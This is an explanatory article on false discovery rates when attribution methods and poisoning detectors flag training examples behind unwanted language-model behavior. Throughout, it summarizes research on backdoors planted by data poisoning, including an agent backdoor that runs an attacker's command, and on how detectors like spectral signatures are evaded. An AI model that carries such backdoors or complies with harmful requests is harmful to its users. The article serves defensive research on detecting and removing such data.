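# Controlling false discoveries when flagging training examples behind unwanted model behavior

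## Why are most flags wrong when culprits are rare?

A machine learning model gets its behavior from training examples. For a language model, these are usually web documents in pretraining and prompts paired with desired responses in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns the raw model into an assistant. Sometimes the finished model does something its developers did not want, such as writing gibberish after a certain phrase or complying with a request it should refuse. Knowing which examples are responsible would let the developers delete them and train again.

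Software can help find the culprits, the examples responsible for the unwanted behavior, by scoring every training example and flagging those that look suspicious. But a training set may hold millions of examples and only a few hundred culprits, so most of the flags can be wrong even if the software is rarely wrong about any single example.

### From training examples to scores

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the output of an attribution method as a list of real numbers, one per training example, for a given test input. These numbers are called influence scores, and a million training examples yield a million of them for each behavior. To flag examples, someone has to choose a cut-off, for instance by taking the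 ten highest scores.

A poisoning detector looks only for poisoned examples, which someone planted in the training data to make a model misbehave. Often the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, a phrase or pattern that the attacker chose, and researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor. The detector can run before anyone has trained a model or seen it misbehave. Some detectors search for known signatures, such as a rare string, and others for text that looks anomalous. An attribution method starts from an observed behavior and may well point to an example that nobody planted, such as a sincere but mistaken web page. This difference matters little for the statistics at first, because either tool can produce a score for every example and a list of flags.

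The textbook measure of an example's contribution is leave-one-out influence. Train a model on the full data and call its parameters θ. Remove one example z, train again, and call the new parameters θ₋z. Let q stand for the behavior in question, written as an input together with the unwanted output, and let L be the loss, a number that is low when the model finds that output likely. Then

leave-one-out influence of z on q = L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ).

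A positive value means that the unwanted output becomes less likely without z, so z was helping to produce it. Measuring this takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. The result is also noisy, because two runs on identical data differ in their random initialization and data order. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore concludes that a method can agree better with leave-one-out results without getting better at finding the relevant examples.

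Influence functions approximate the same quantity without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics. Instead of removing z, imagine raising its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount ε. The best parameters then shift at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on z fastest, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z from a set of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n, and the chain rule carries the shift over to q:

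leave-one-out influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The score is large when z and q pull the parameters in the same direction, after correcting for how strongly the other examples resist movement in that direction. (Papers differ on the sign and often drop the 1/n.) Koh and Liang found that the formula closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the standard repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it was meant to capture.

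*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a spectrum with gradient-based scores like these at one end and subset retraining at the other. Subset retraining means training many models on random subsets of the data and relating their behavior to which examples were included.

### Terms for counting errors

For each training example, the null hypothesis is that the example is not a culprit. If that is true, the example is innocent, and a flag on it is a false flag, which statisticians call a false discovery. Every error rate depends on the definition of a culprit, and people can disagree about that definition. A culprit could be an example that an attacker planted, or one without which the behavior would vanish.

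A p-value measures how surprising an example's score would be if the example were innocent. If the example is innocent (the null hypothesis), its p-value falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. A developer who flags every example with a p-value of 0.01 or less will therefore flag any given innocent example with probability at most 1%. This keeps the expected false positive rate, the share of innocent examples that are flagged, at or below 1%. But a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that an example has a 1% chance of being innocent, and reading it that way is an especially serious mistake when culprits are rare.

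The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of flags in one list that are false, or zero if the list is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure, so with an FDR of 10%, some lists can have a higher FDP if others have a lower one. The family-wise error rate, a much stricter criterion, is the probability that a list contains at least one false flag. Recall is the share of culprits flagged in a single list, and power is its expected value.

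The false positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of innocent examples, while the FDP is the number of false flags divided by the total number of flags. When nearly all examples are innocent and the detector flags few, the first denominator can be a hundred or more times larger than the second. A detector can therefore have a very low false positive rate even when nearly all of its flags are wrong.

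### A million examples and 250 culprits

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 examples, of which 250 are culprits. A detector flags 90% of the culprits and 1% of the other examples. On average, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprits | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Innocent examples | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,223 | 989,777 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,998 innocent examples that were flagged are 1% of all 999,750 innocent examples, which is the false positive rate. They are also about 98% of the 10,223 flagged examples, which is the FDP. If errors on different examples are roughly independent, the FDP hardly varies between repetitions with this many flags, so the FDR is also about 98%.

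Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a flagged example is a culprit equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by the power and divided by the false positive rate. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds by 90, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds were 1 to 3,999 before the flag, so they are still only about 1 to 44 after it.

If the detector's false positive rate were ten times lower, at 0.1%, it would still produce about 1,000 false flags. Even if it still flagged 90% of the culprits, which is generous because a stricter cut-off normally misses more of them, it would make only 225 true flags, and about 82% of all flags would be wrong. With 225 true flags, lowering the FDP to 10% would mean allowing only 25 false flags among 999,750 innocent examples, or about one in 40,000. Controlling the family-wise error rate is much stricter, since even a false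 positive rate of one in a million would give about a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent.

These detectors are invented, but Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that support a given fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For facts that only the model with the full data had learned, they checked whether an influence method ranked the withheld sentences highest. Each ranking covered five million background sentences plus the ones that mention both halves of the fact. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were supporting sentences in one corpus, and at most 26% in another. If seven of the top ten are wrong, the false positive rate across five million sentences is only about 0.00014%, but the FDP is 70%.

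Many of the wrongly flagged sentences were still related to the fact. In the Wikipedia corpus, about two thirds of the top ten for one leading method mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris without France. Such sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, so some of those flags would be correct under a looser definition of a culprit. The results also depended heavily on the target property. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten had the target property.

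### How rare culprits can be

The best evidence on whether 250 in a million is a realistic figure comes from deliberate poisoning, where researchers know exactly how many examples they planted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not.

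Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

The worked example therefore greatly understates the proportion of flags that would be wrong. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents. The detector with a 1% false positive rate would then raise about 1.5 million false flags alongside the same 225 true ones, so roughly one flag in 6,900 would be right. For the smallest model, it would raise about 71,000 false flags. Because false flags increase in proportion to the size of the training set while the number of culprits stays nearly constant, a detector of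 fixed quality produces a less accurate list for every larger model.

Anthropic, in its summary of the experiments, calls it unclear whether the constant count holds for still larger models or for behaviors more harmful than the gibberish in its main experiment. A follow-up on a harder target suggests that counts can be much higher. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. In their main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the effect was much weaker but still present in the single model they trained.

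Most flags are wrong even at the larger of these shares. If one example in 1,000 is a culprit, only about 8% of the examples flagged by the detector with 90% power and a 1% false positive rate are culprits. Hu and colleagues add that with so few poisoned documents, a filter needs near-perfect recall. This makes the problem harder, because the usual way to raise recall is to loosen the cut-off, which also flags more innocent documents.

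Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and culprits usually make up a larger share of them, but here too clean data gives less protection than one might expect. Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered most. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,000 poisoned examples had no measurable effect on its own. Adding up to 100,000 clean examples of the same format made the effect appear and grow, even though the poisoned examples ended up as just under 5% of the data. The same examples can thus matter in one training set and not in another, so it is hard to call an example a culprit without considering the rest of the set.

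All these counts are for planted examples. An unwanted behavior can also come from many ordinary examples, and then a much smaller share of flags would be wrong at the same error rates. A developer who has just discovered the behavior often won't know which case applies.

### What false flags cost

How much harm a list that is 98% wrong does depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer in the worked example deletes everything flagged and retrains, they lose about 10,000 innocent examples, or 1% of the data, which may be an acceptable loss for a large web corpus. The deletion also removes 225 of the 250 culprits, and the remaining 25 are well under the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But false flags tend to fall on examples that resemble the culprits, as the sentences about Paris did, so the deletions may be concentrated in one topic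 and remove useful knowledge about it. In a fine-tuning set that people wrote by hand, deleting an innocent example also wastes the work of writing it.

Ranking sources by their number of flags can lead to accusing an innocent one. At a false positive rate of 1%, a website that contributed 50,000 innocent documents to the million will collect about 500 flags, more than twice as many as an attacker's site that hosts all 250 planted documents. Dividing by the size of each source would fix this error, but only if the attacker keeps the planted documents in one place. Sindlinger and colleagues list unwarranted blame among the risks of relying on influence scores, along with unfair compensation, since some proposals would pay data owners according to their data's influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes another risk, that a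 bad-faith accuser could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports the charge.

False flags can also leave the real cause in place, which is easy to overlook because the true flags are on the list too. Suppose the developer wants every example read before it is deleted and has a reviewer check 50 flags at random. If 2% of the flags are correct, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 50 is a culprit, in which case the reviewer may reasonably conclude that the detector found nothing. A team that read 1,000 flags would find about 22 culprits. If it deleted only those, about 228 would remain, nearly as many as the 250 that were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested.

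## How do attribution and poisoning detectors choose their cut-offs today?

Researchers mostly set the cut-off by one of five rules. They flag a fixed number of top-ranked examples, a fixed percentage of the dataset, a multiple of the assumed number of examples that cause the behavior, every example whose score is far enough from the median, or every example above a threshold that worked on labeled data. A threshold from labeled data can limit the false positive rate, but none of the rules limits the false discovery rate. When only a few examples in a large dataset cause the behavior, several of the rules guarantee that most flags are wrong.

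### Taking the top of the ranking

The simplest rule is to flag the k examples with the highest scores. This limits how many examples someone has to read or delete, but it doesn't set an error rate. If m examples in the dataset cause the behavior, any ranking produces at least k − m false flags when k is larger than m, and misses at least m − k of those examples when k is smaller. A sensible choice of k therefore depends on m, which the developer usually doesn't know.

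Researchers who plant the culprits themselves do know it. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 unsafe conversations into about 41,700 safe ones and fine-tuned language models on the result. Their method, DABUF, scores each training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient on a few known unsafe examples. To find those few, a moderation classifier proposes fewer than 200 candidates from the training set and people check them. DABUF then flags the top 100, almost exactly the right number for 97 culprits. Even so, about half of the flags were false. In a second test with about 65 culprits, the FDP was 43% for one model and 47% for another, but there even a perfect ranking would have had an FDP of about 35%, simply because the list had 100 places to fill. (The paper puts the share of culprits below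 0.025%. Its own counts give 0.23% and 0.16%.)

k is harder to choose when nobody planted the examples that cause the behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traced an accidental flaw in the open language model OLMo 2 7B. One stage of the model's training used 378,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response to prefer and a response to avoid. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

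To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each prompt, they subtracted the internal activations for the old response from those for the new one, then averaged the differences into a single direction, called a probe. They computed the same kind of difference for the two responses in each preference pair and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. Finally, they removed the top n pairs, for several values of n up to 30,000, and retrained the model.

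Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses on 120 test prompts by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, so the researchers also checked which models' preferred responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

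The list clearly contained pairs that mattered. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, as one would expect of a pair that contributes to the unwanted behavior. But nobody knows how far down the list this pattern continues or how many of the 30,000 pairs mattered, and the figure of 30,000 isn't based on any error rate. The choice of n even affected which method looked best. At the smallest n, a gradient-based ranking and a ranking by a language model's toxicity ratings both beat the probe.

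Flagging a fixed percentage of examples is a top-k rule in which k grows with the dataset. *Concept Influence* applied this rule to four fine-tuning sets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken math or misaligned opinions. It ranked the examples by their influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", removed or kept the top share, and retrained. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model that a judge rated more evil than one trained on the whole set. Since half the examples were misaligned, flagging at random would have given an FDP of only about 50%, and a top-10% list could have been entirely correct. If a dataset had a million examples and 250 culprits, the same 10% rule would flag 100,000 examples, at least 99,750 of them falsely.

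### Rules from older backdoor defenses

The other three rules go back to defenses for image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) observed that a backdoor leaves a trace in the vectors a network uses to represent its training images. Their algorithm trains a network on the suspect data. Within each class, it subtracts the average vector from every image's vector and finds the direction along which the results vary most. An image's score is the square of its component along that direction. A small group of poisoned images should score high because their shared trigger moves their vectors the same way.

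The user sets the cut-off by supplying an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that many from every class, including the clean ones, and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class and the user correctly sets the limit at 500, the algorithm as published removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of them are poisoned, so the false discovery proportion (FDP) is at least 93%. Within the poisoned class alone, it is at least a third.

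Tran and colleagues also prove that the scores separate clean from poisoned images under a certain condition. Let π be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. If the squared distance between the groups' average vectors is at least 6σ²/π, there is a threshold with less than a share π of the clean images above it and less than a share π of the poisoned images below it. Ignoring sampling error, the clean images above this threshold make up less than π(1 − π) of the class and the poisoned images above it make up more than π(1 − π), so the FDP within the class is below 50%. No other rule here comes as close to bounding false flags, but the bound is loose, and a developer can't check the condition without already knowing which images are poisoned.

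The rule flags just as many examples when an attack doesn't separate poisoned examples from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defense on poisoned images that had correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. With the default cut at the 85th percentile, the defense flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the 135 were poisoned. In the best test, the defense flagged almost half of the poisoned images, for an FDP of roughly 65%. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

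Distance from the median is the rule in Neural Cleanse, another early defense, which inspects a finished classifier instead of its training examples. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose a given class, and repeats this for every class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small change, because the trigger acts as a shortcut. To judge what is unusual, the method takes the median size of the changes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Then

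anomaly index of a class = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Unlike the ordinary standard deviation, this estimate hardly changes when one class has an extreme value. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its change is unusually small and its index is above 2.

The 2022 paper describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This confuses a p-value with the probability that the model is clean. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its center, so a clean class has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below it. If the classes were independent, a clean classifier with ten classes would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one flag. If one in 100 such models had a backdoor and the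 rule caught all of those, only about 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes gave very high false positive rates, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Scores of this type are still a routine check. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on vision models, uses one to rank suspicious classes.

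Another problem with applying the rule to influence scores is that they may not follow a normal distribution. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that the sizes of training examples' gradients have a long tail, since short responses tend to have larger gradients. A score that depends on gradient size could then put many harmless examples far from the median just because their responses are short.

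The remaining option is to tune the cut-off on labeled data. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* reports some detection rates at a false positive rate of 10%, using the threshold that 10% of known clean models exceed. A developer with labeled training examples can set a threshold the same way. This gives an expected false positive rate for new data, provided that the new innocent examples resemble the labeled ones, but it doesn't give a false discovery rate.

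The table shows the lowest FDP that each rule allows for the million examples with 250 culprits, assuming the detector lists as many culprits as will fit.

| Rule | Flags | Lowest possible FDP |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 0%, but the list misses at least 150 culprits |
| Top 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.2% |
| Top 10% | 100,000 | 99.75% |
| 1.5 times an assumed 1,000 culprits | 1,500 | 83% |
| Anomaly index above 2 on the high side, if innocent scores are normal | about 23,000 | 98.9% |
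| Threshold that 1% of innocent examples exceed | about 10,200 | 97.6% |

Only the top 100 leaves room for an accurate list, and nothing in the rule makes the list accurate.

### What the reported measures leave open

Studies of attribution methods often report precision at k, the share of the top k examples that are culprits, which equals 1 minus the FDP of that list. Some published values are very high. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones, then traced harmful responses back to training examples with a method they call representation gradient tracing. For each example, the method joins the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to the gradient that indicates how this state should change to produce the first token of the response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the combined vectors of a training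 example and a test example. Precision at 250 was between 97% and 99%, or two to nine false flags on average. It was above 99% on a similar test with a backdoor.

Older methods did much worse on the same data, and their FDP depended strongly on k. For Llama 2 7B, one of the three models, the gradient-based method LESS had a precision of 90% at k = 10, 61% at k = 50 and 24% at k = 250. The FDP of a single ranking therefore rose from 10% to 76% as k increased, and nobody could tell where it became unacceptable without the labels.

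The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require choosing a k. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off is loosened one example at a time. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of culprits in the data. AUPRC is useful for comparing rankings on the same dataset, but it averages over all cut-offs, so it doesn't give the FDP at the cut-off a developer will use.

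A detector's accuracy can change drastically with the harmless examples in the data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that hides between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. A harder version adds 66 to 121 conversations, about 1% more data, in which the assistant refuses an unsafe request. Developers include such refusals on purpose to make models safer, but they resemble the unsafe conversations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding them lowered the average AUPRC of LESS, the best attribution method in the easier version, from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for a simple comparison of the model's internal representations, which the benchmark treats as a baseline rather than an attribution method, fell from 0.989 to 0.585. The score for Wildguard, a moderation classifier that reads the text itself, barely changed.

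The benchmark also makes the task easier by giving each method example prompts and unsafe responses from the same collection as the training examples it has to find. When Jiao and colleagues instead gave the methods a small model's own unsafe responses, the AUPRC of five gradient-based methods on one collection fell from about 1 to below 0.01, no better than a random ranking. A developer who has only seen the model misbehave has only such responses to work with.

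Behavior after retraining is the measure closest to what developers care about, and the second test of Pan and colleagues suggests that two lists with the same FDP can differ greatly in their effect on it. DABUF and the classifier Llama Guard each flagged 100 examples, with the same precision (57%, an FDP of 43%) and the same recall (86%). A Llama 3 model gave unsafe answers to 5% of the test prompts after training without DABUF's list, and to 50% after training without Llama Guard's list, the same rate as with no filtering. The test had only 20 prompts, so this compares one unsafe answer with ten, and some of the gap may be seed noise, the variation between training runs on the same data.

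On one collection, Jiao and colleagues tested a ranking with an AUPRC of 0.98, so almost all of its top 30 examples must have been culprits. Yet removing those 30 and retraining raised the rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%, while removing the top 30 from LESS, whose AUPRC was 0.77, lowered it to 55%. Seed noise could explain this, because they averaged only over five rounds of generating answers. Whatever the explanation, one can't infer a list's FDP from the retrained model's behavior.

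### The same detector on a larger dataset

Any of these results can give a bound on the FDR for a new dataset only if we assume that the new data has a similar share of culprits and similar innocent examples. The share alone can greatly change the FDR, even for a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times lower than in the earlier example.

| | 250 culprits in 5,000 | 250 culprits in 1,000,000 |
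|---|---|---|
| True flags | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| False flags | 4.75 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 98% | 19% |
| FDP | 2% | 81% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A paper could truthfully report 98% precision on the smaller dataset, but if a developer ran the detector on the larger one, most of the examples it flagged would be false positives.

The same calculation applies to Li and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, where about three of the 4,750 innocent examples ranked in the top 250, a false positive rate of 0.06%. If the same score threshold flagged that proportion of a million innocent examples, it would produce about 630 false flags alongside 247 true ones, and precision would fall from 99% to 28%. The true rate could be much lower than 0.06%, but a test of this size can't establish that. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in N independent trials are compatible, at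 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3/N. Even a detector that made no mistakes on 4,750 innocent examples might therefore make about 630 in a million. Showing that it makes at most 25 in a million would require about 120,000 innocent examples with no false flags, drawn at random from the same population as the innocent examples in the new dataset.

Flagging the top 250 examples instead of reusing the score threshold doesn't solve the problem. The larger dataset has about 210 times as many innocent examples, so more of them will have scores extreme enough to displace culprits from the top 250. The number of culprits displaced depends on the far tail of the innocent scores, and a benchmark with a few thousand innocent examples contains almost no information about that tail.

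Recall and the false positive rate may also change from one dataset to another. In *Concept Influence*, fast approximations that skip the compute-heavy gradient calculations did well when the fine-tuning data was close to the behavior being tested. On the dataset of math mistakes, the fastest one sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. FAR.AI, where most of the researchers work, says in its summary of the paper that the approximations degrade when the data differs significantly from the test setting.

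### When a simple cut-off is enough

A developer who only wants to repair the model may not need to know the false discovery proportion (FDP). If deleting a clean example does little harm, a long list that contains the examples responsible is better than a short, accurate one that misses half of them. Experiments support this argument. After the removal step of Tran and colleagues, the retrained networks still classified 92–93% of ordinary images correctly, similar to a network trained on clean data. In one of the least successful cases, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the removal, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

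*Concept Influence* has a more extreme example from OpenAssistant Conversations, a real collection of human-written dialogues, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of its English dialogues raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that looked safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The discarded 95% would be a very poor list of flags, since about 97% of it was not toxic even if it included every toxic dialogue, but discarding it did not lower the instruction-following score.

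Retraining also tests the list as a whole, without labels for individual examples. Goodfire compared its filtered models with models trained after removing the same number of pairs at random. Besides harmful responses, it checked mathematics and instruction following, which stayed roughly unchanged with filtering, and needless refusals, which became slightly more common. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, says that in later work on its preference data it similarly tested targeted changes and measured whether the unwanted compliance shrank without a loss of the broader gains. If a list passes such a test, a developer can reasonably use the retrained model even if most of the flags were false.

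The test requires a training run for every cut-off, which is practical for many fine-tuning jobs but rarely for pretraining. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, a 2026 follow-up on about 260,000 preference pairs, promotes its targeted fixes as a way to avoid the "guess-and-retrain loop". Anyone who tries several cut-offs and keeps the best also needs to check it on fresh test prompts, because it may have scored best partly by luck. The test may also fail, as it often did in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, and a failure doesn't show whether the flags were wrong.

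False flags do more harm when the developer does something other than delete the flagged examples. Swapping the responses in a wrongly flagged preference pair teaches the model to prefer the worse answer, and Goodfire saw a small drop in mathematics performance after swapping. Deletion can also do harm if the false flags fall on valuable examples. In the harder version of DATE-LM, attribution methods put many refusals among their top 100, and deleting those refusals would remove some of the data that makes the model safer.

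A list of flagged examples can be useful for repair but poor evidence of what caused the behavior. When Xiao and Aranguri looked for the language models behind the harmful preference pairs, they tried four ranking methods, and each picked a different set of four models. Removing all the pairs from one of these sets can reduce the behavior even if most of those pairs didn't contribute to it, so the reduction doesn't show that all four models were responsible.

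## What would make a flag false?

A detector may come with a guarantee that, on average, at most 10% of its flags are false. The guarantee is meaningful only once someone specifies the null hypothesis, which determines what counts as a false flag.

Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor with 250 planted documents when 200 would have been enough. If a developer removes one planted document, the backdoor works as before. Flagging that document is correct if the null hypothesis is "nobody planted this example", but it is a false discovery if the null hypothesis is "removing this example changes nothing". A list of 100 flags that includes 90 of the planted documents could therefore have a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 10% under the first null hypothesis and 100% under the second.

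### Five candidate null hypotheses

The last column of the table applies each candidate to one of these 250 documents.

| Null hypothesis | The example is innocent if | What could settle it | One of the 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | nobody planted it | a record of where it came from | culprit |
| Leave-one-out | removing it changes nothing, given all the others | retraining without it | innocent |
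| Average effect | its average effect over random subsets of the data is zero | subset retraining | culprit, but the effect is far too small to measure in random halves |
| Minimum effect | its effect is no larger than a stated minimum | retraining, with enough runs to measure the effect precisely | innocent for any practical minimum |
| Typical score | its score is typical of clean examples | a clean reference set | depends on its score |

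The provenance null suits a developer who wants to catch an attacker. It does not depend on whether the example had any effect, so a flag on a sincere but mistaken web page counts as false, however much harm the page did.

The leave-one-out null hypothesis suits a developer who wants to know whether deleting a single example would help. But the exact calculation assumes deterministic training, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. The result of training a neural network varies with the random seed, so the null hypothesis has to refer to an average over many training runs.

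The typical-score null is the easiest to test, but rejecting it is only evidence that an example's score is unusual, not that the example caused the behavior. A harmless example can have an unusual score because its response is short. To conclude anything about causes, a developer has to assume that examples with no effect on the behavior have scores like those of clean examples.

These differences also matter in practice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave broadly. In one test, they mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and ranked the examples in two ways. The moderation classifier WildGuard separated bad from good advice almost perfectly, while EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions, made more mistakes. If "bad advice" defines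 a culprit, the FDP in the top 20% of each ranking was 0% for WildGuard and about 4% for EK-FAC. Yet the model misbehaved slightly less after training without EK-FAC's top 20% than without WildGuard's, which suggests that the list with more false flags by label contained the examples that mattered more.

### Ten near-duplicates

Suppose ten near-identical web pages make the same false claim, and a model trained on any one of them will repeat it. Removing any one page has no effect while the other nine remain, so the leave-one-out null hypothesis is true for each page. Flagging all ten therefore produces ten false flags, even though removing them all would remove the behavior.

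Adding up the individual effects doesn't help, because if all ten are zero, their sum is zero too. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes the risk from such clusters. It compared the estimated and actual effects of removing 1,700 groups of training points per dataset, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. The estimates tended to be too low, except for some groups with a negative influence on the test loss.

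Individual effects also don't always add up. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) ranked training examples by their leave-one-out effect on a test example. On average, removing the top two changed the test loss less than removing only the top one, because a single removal can restructure the trees.

Real near-duplicates only partly substitute for each other. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 small language models, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique and the rest formed 100 sets of five near-duplicates, which differed by about one token in the answer. Including a record lowered the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. If any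 one of the five had been a perfect substitute for the others, including a record would have mattered only when the other four were absent, which happens in one of 16 random halves. The average effect for near-duplicates would then have been roughly a sixteenth of the effect for unique records, rather than the observed third.

The models nevertheless reproduced the near-duplicated answers much better than the unique ones, with about five times as much overlap with the true answer on a standard measure. A developer who ranked records by individual effect would therefore have put the unique records first, although the models had memorized the near-duplicated ones better.

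Meeus and colleagues also found that the ratio of influence between the two most influential training examples can reveal near-duplicates. The ratio was about nine for a unique record but only 1.3 for a record with near-duplicates. When they trained another 1,000 models on subsets of 20,000 ordinary photographs, they used low ratios to find near-duplicates that nobody had planted.

The average-effect null is false for each of the ten web pages, so flagging any of them as a culprit would be correct. But in a random half of the data, a page matters only if the other nine are missing, which happens one time in 512. The average effect is therefore about 0.2% of the full effect, too small for most experiments to detect.

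Testing the whole group solves this problem. The null hypothesis becomes "removing all ten pages changes nothing", which is clearly false, so the developer can justifiably flag the group. But the guarantee then covers groups, not individual examples. Suppose a list has nine correctly flagged groups of ten pages and one wrongly flagged group of 10,000. The FDP is 10% if we count groups and 99% if we count pages. Even in a correctly flagged group, some pages may have contributed nothing, since one page out of ten may have caused the entire effect.

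The groups must also be complete. If the developer's software finds only nine of the ten pages, removing those nine doesn't change the model's behavior, so the group appears not to cause it. Software can find copies that differ by a word, but it may miss examples that teach the same thing in completely different words. The developer should form the groups before looking at the scores. Otherwise they could gather high-scoring examples that don't cause the behavior into a group that, by chance, appears to cause it. An ordinary p-value would not account for choosing the group by its scores.

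### When every example has some effect

Near-duplicates can make examples that contribute to the behavior look as if they don't. A null hypothesis of exactly zero effect also has the opposite problem, because it can count almost every example as a contributor. Each example changes parameters that the model uses for all its outputs, so its effect on any given behavior is probably tiny but not exactly zero. If no effect is exactly zero, no flag can be false, and the developer could flag the whole training set and truthfully report an FDR of 0%.

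Geneticists have long faced this problem when looking for genes whose activity differs between tissues, such as healthy and diseased ones. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which presents a widely used program for this, argues that genes are so interconnected that an effect of exactly zero is implausible for many if not most of them. With enough samples, the program would flag even genes with a very small effect. *Comparison of seven methods for producing Affymetrix expression scores* adds that the estimated FDR for every gene would then approach zero, making it hard to interpret.

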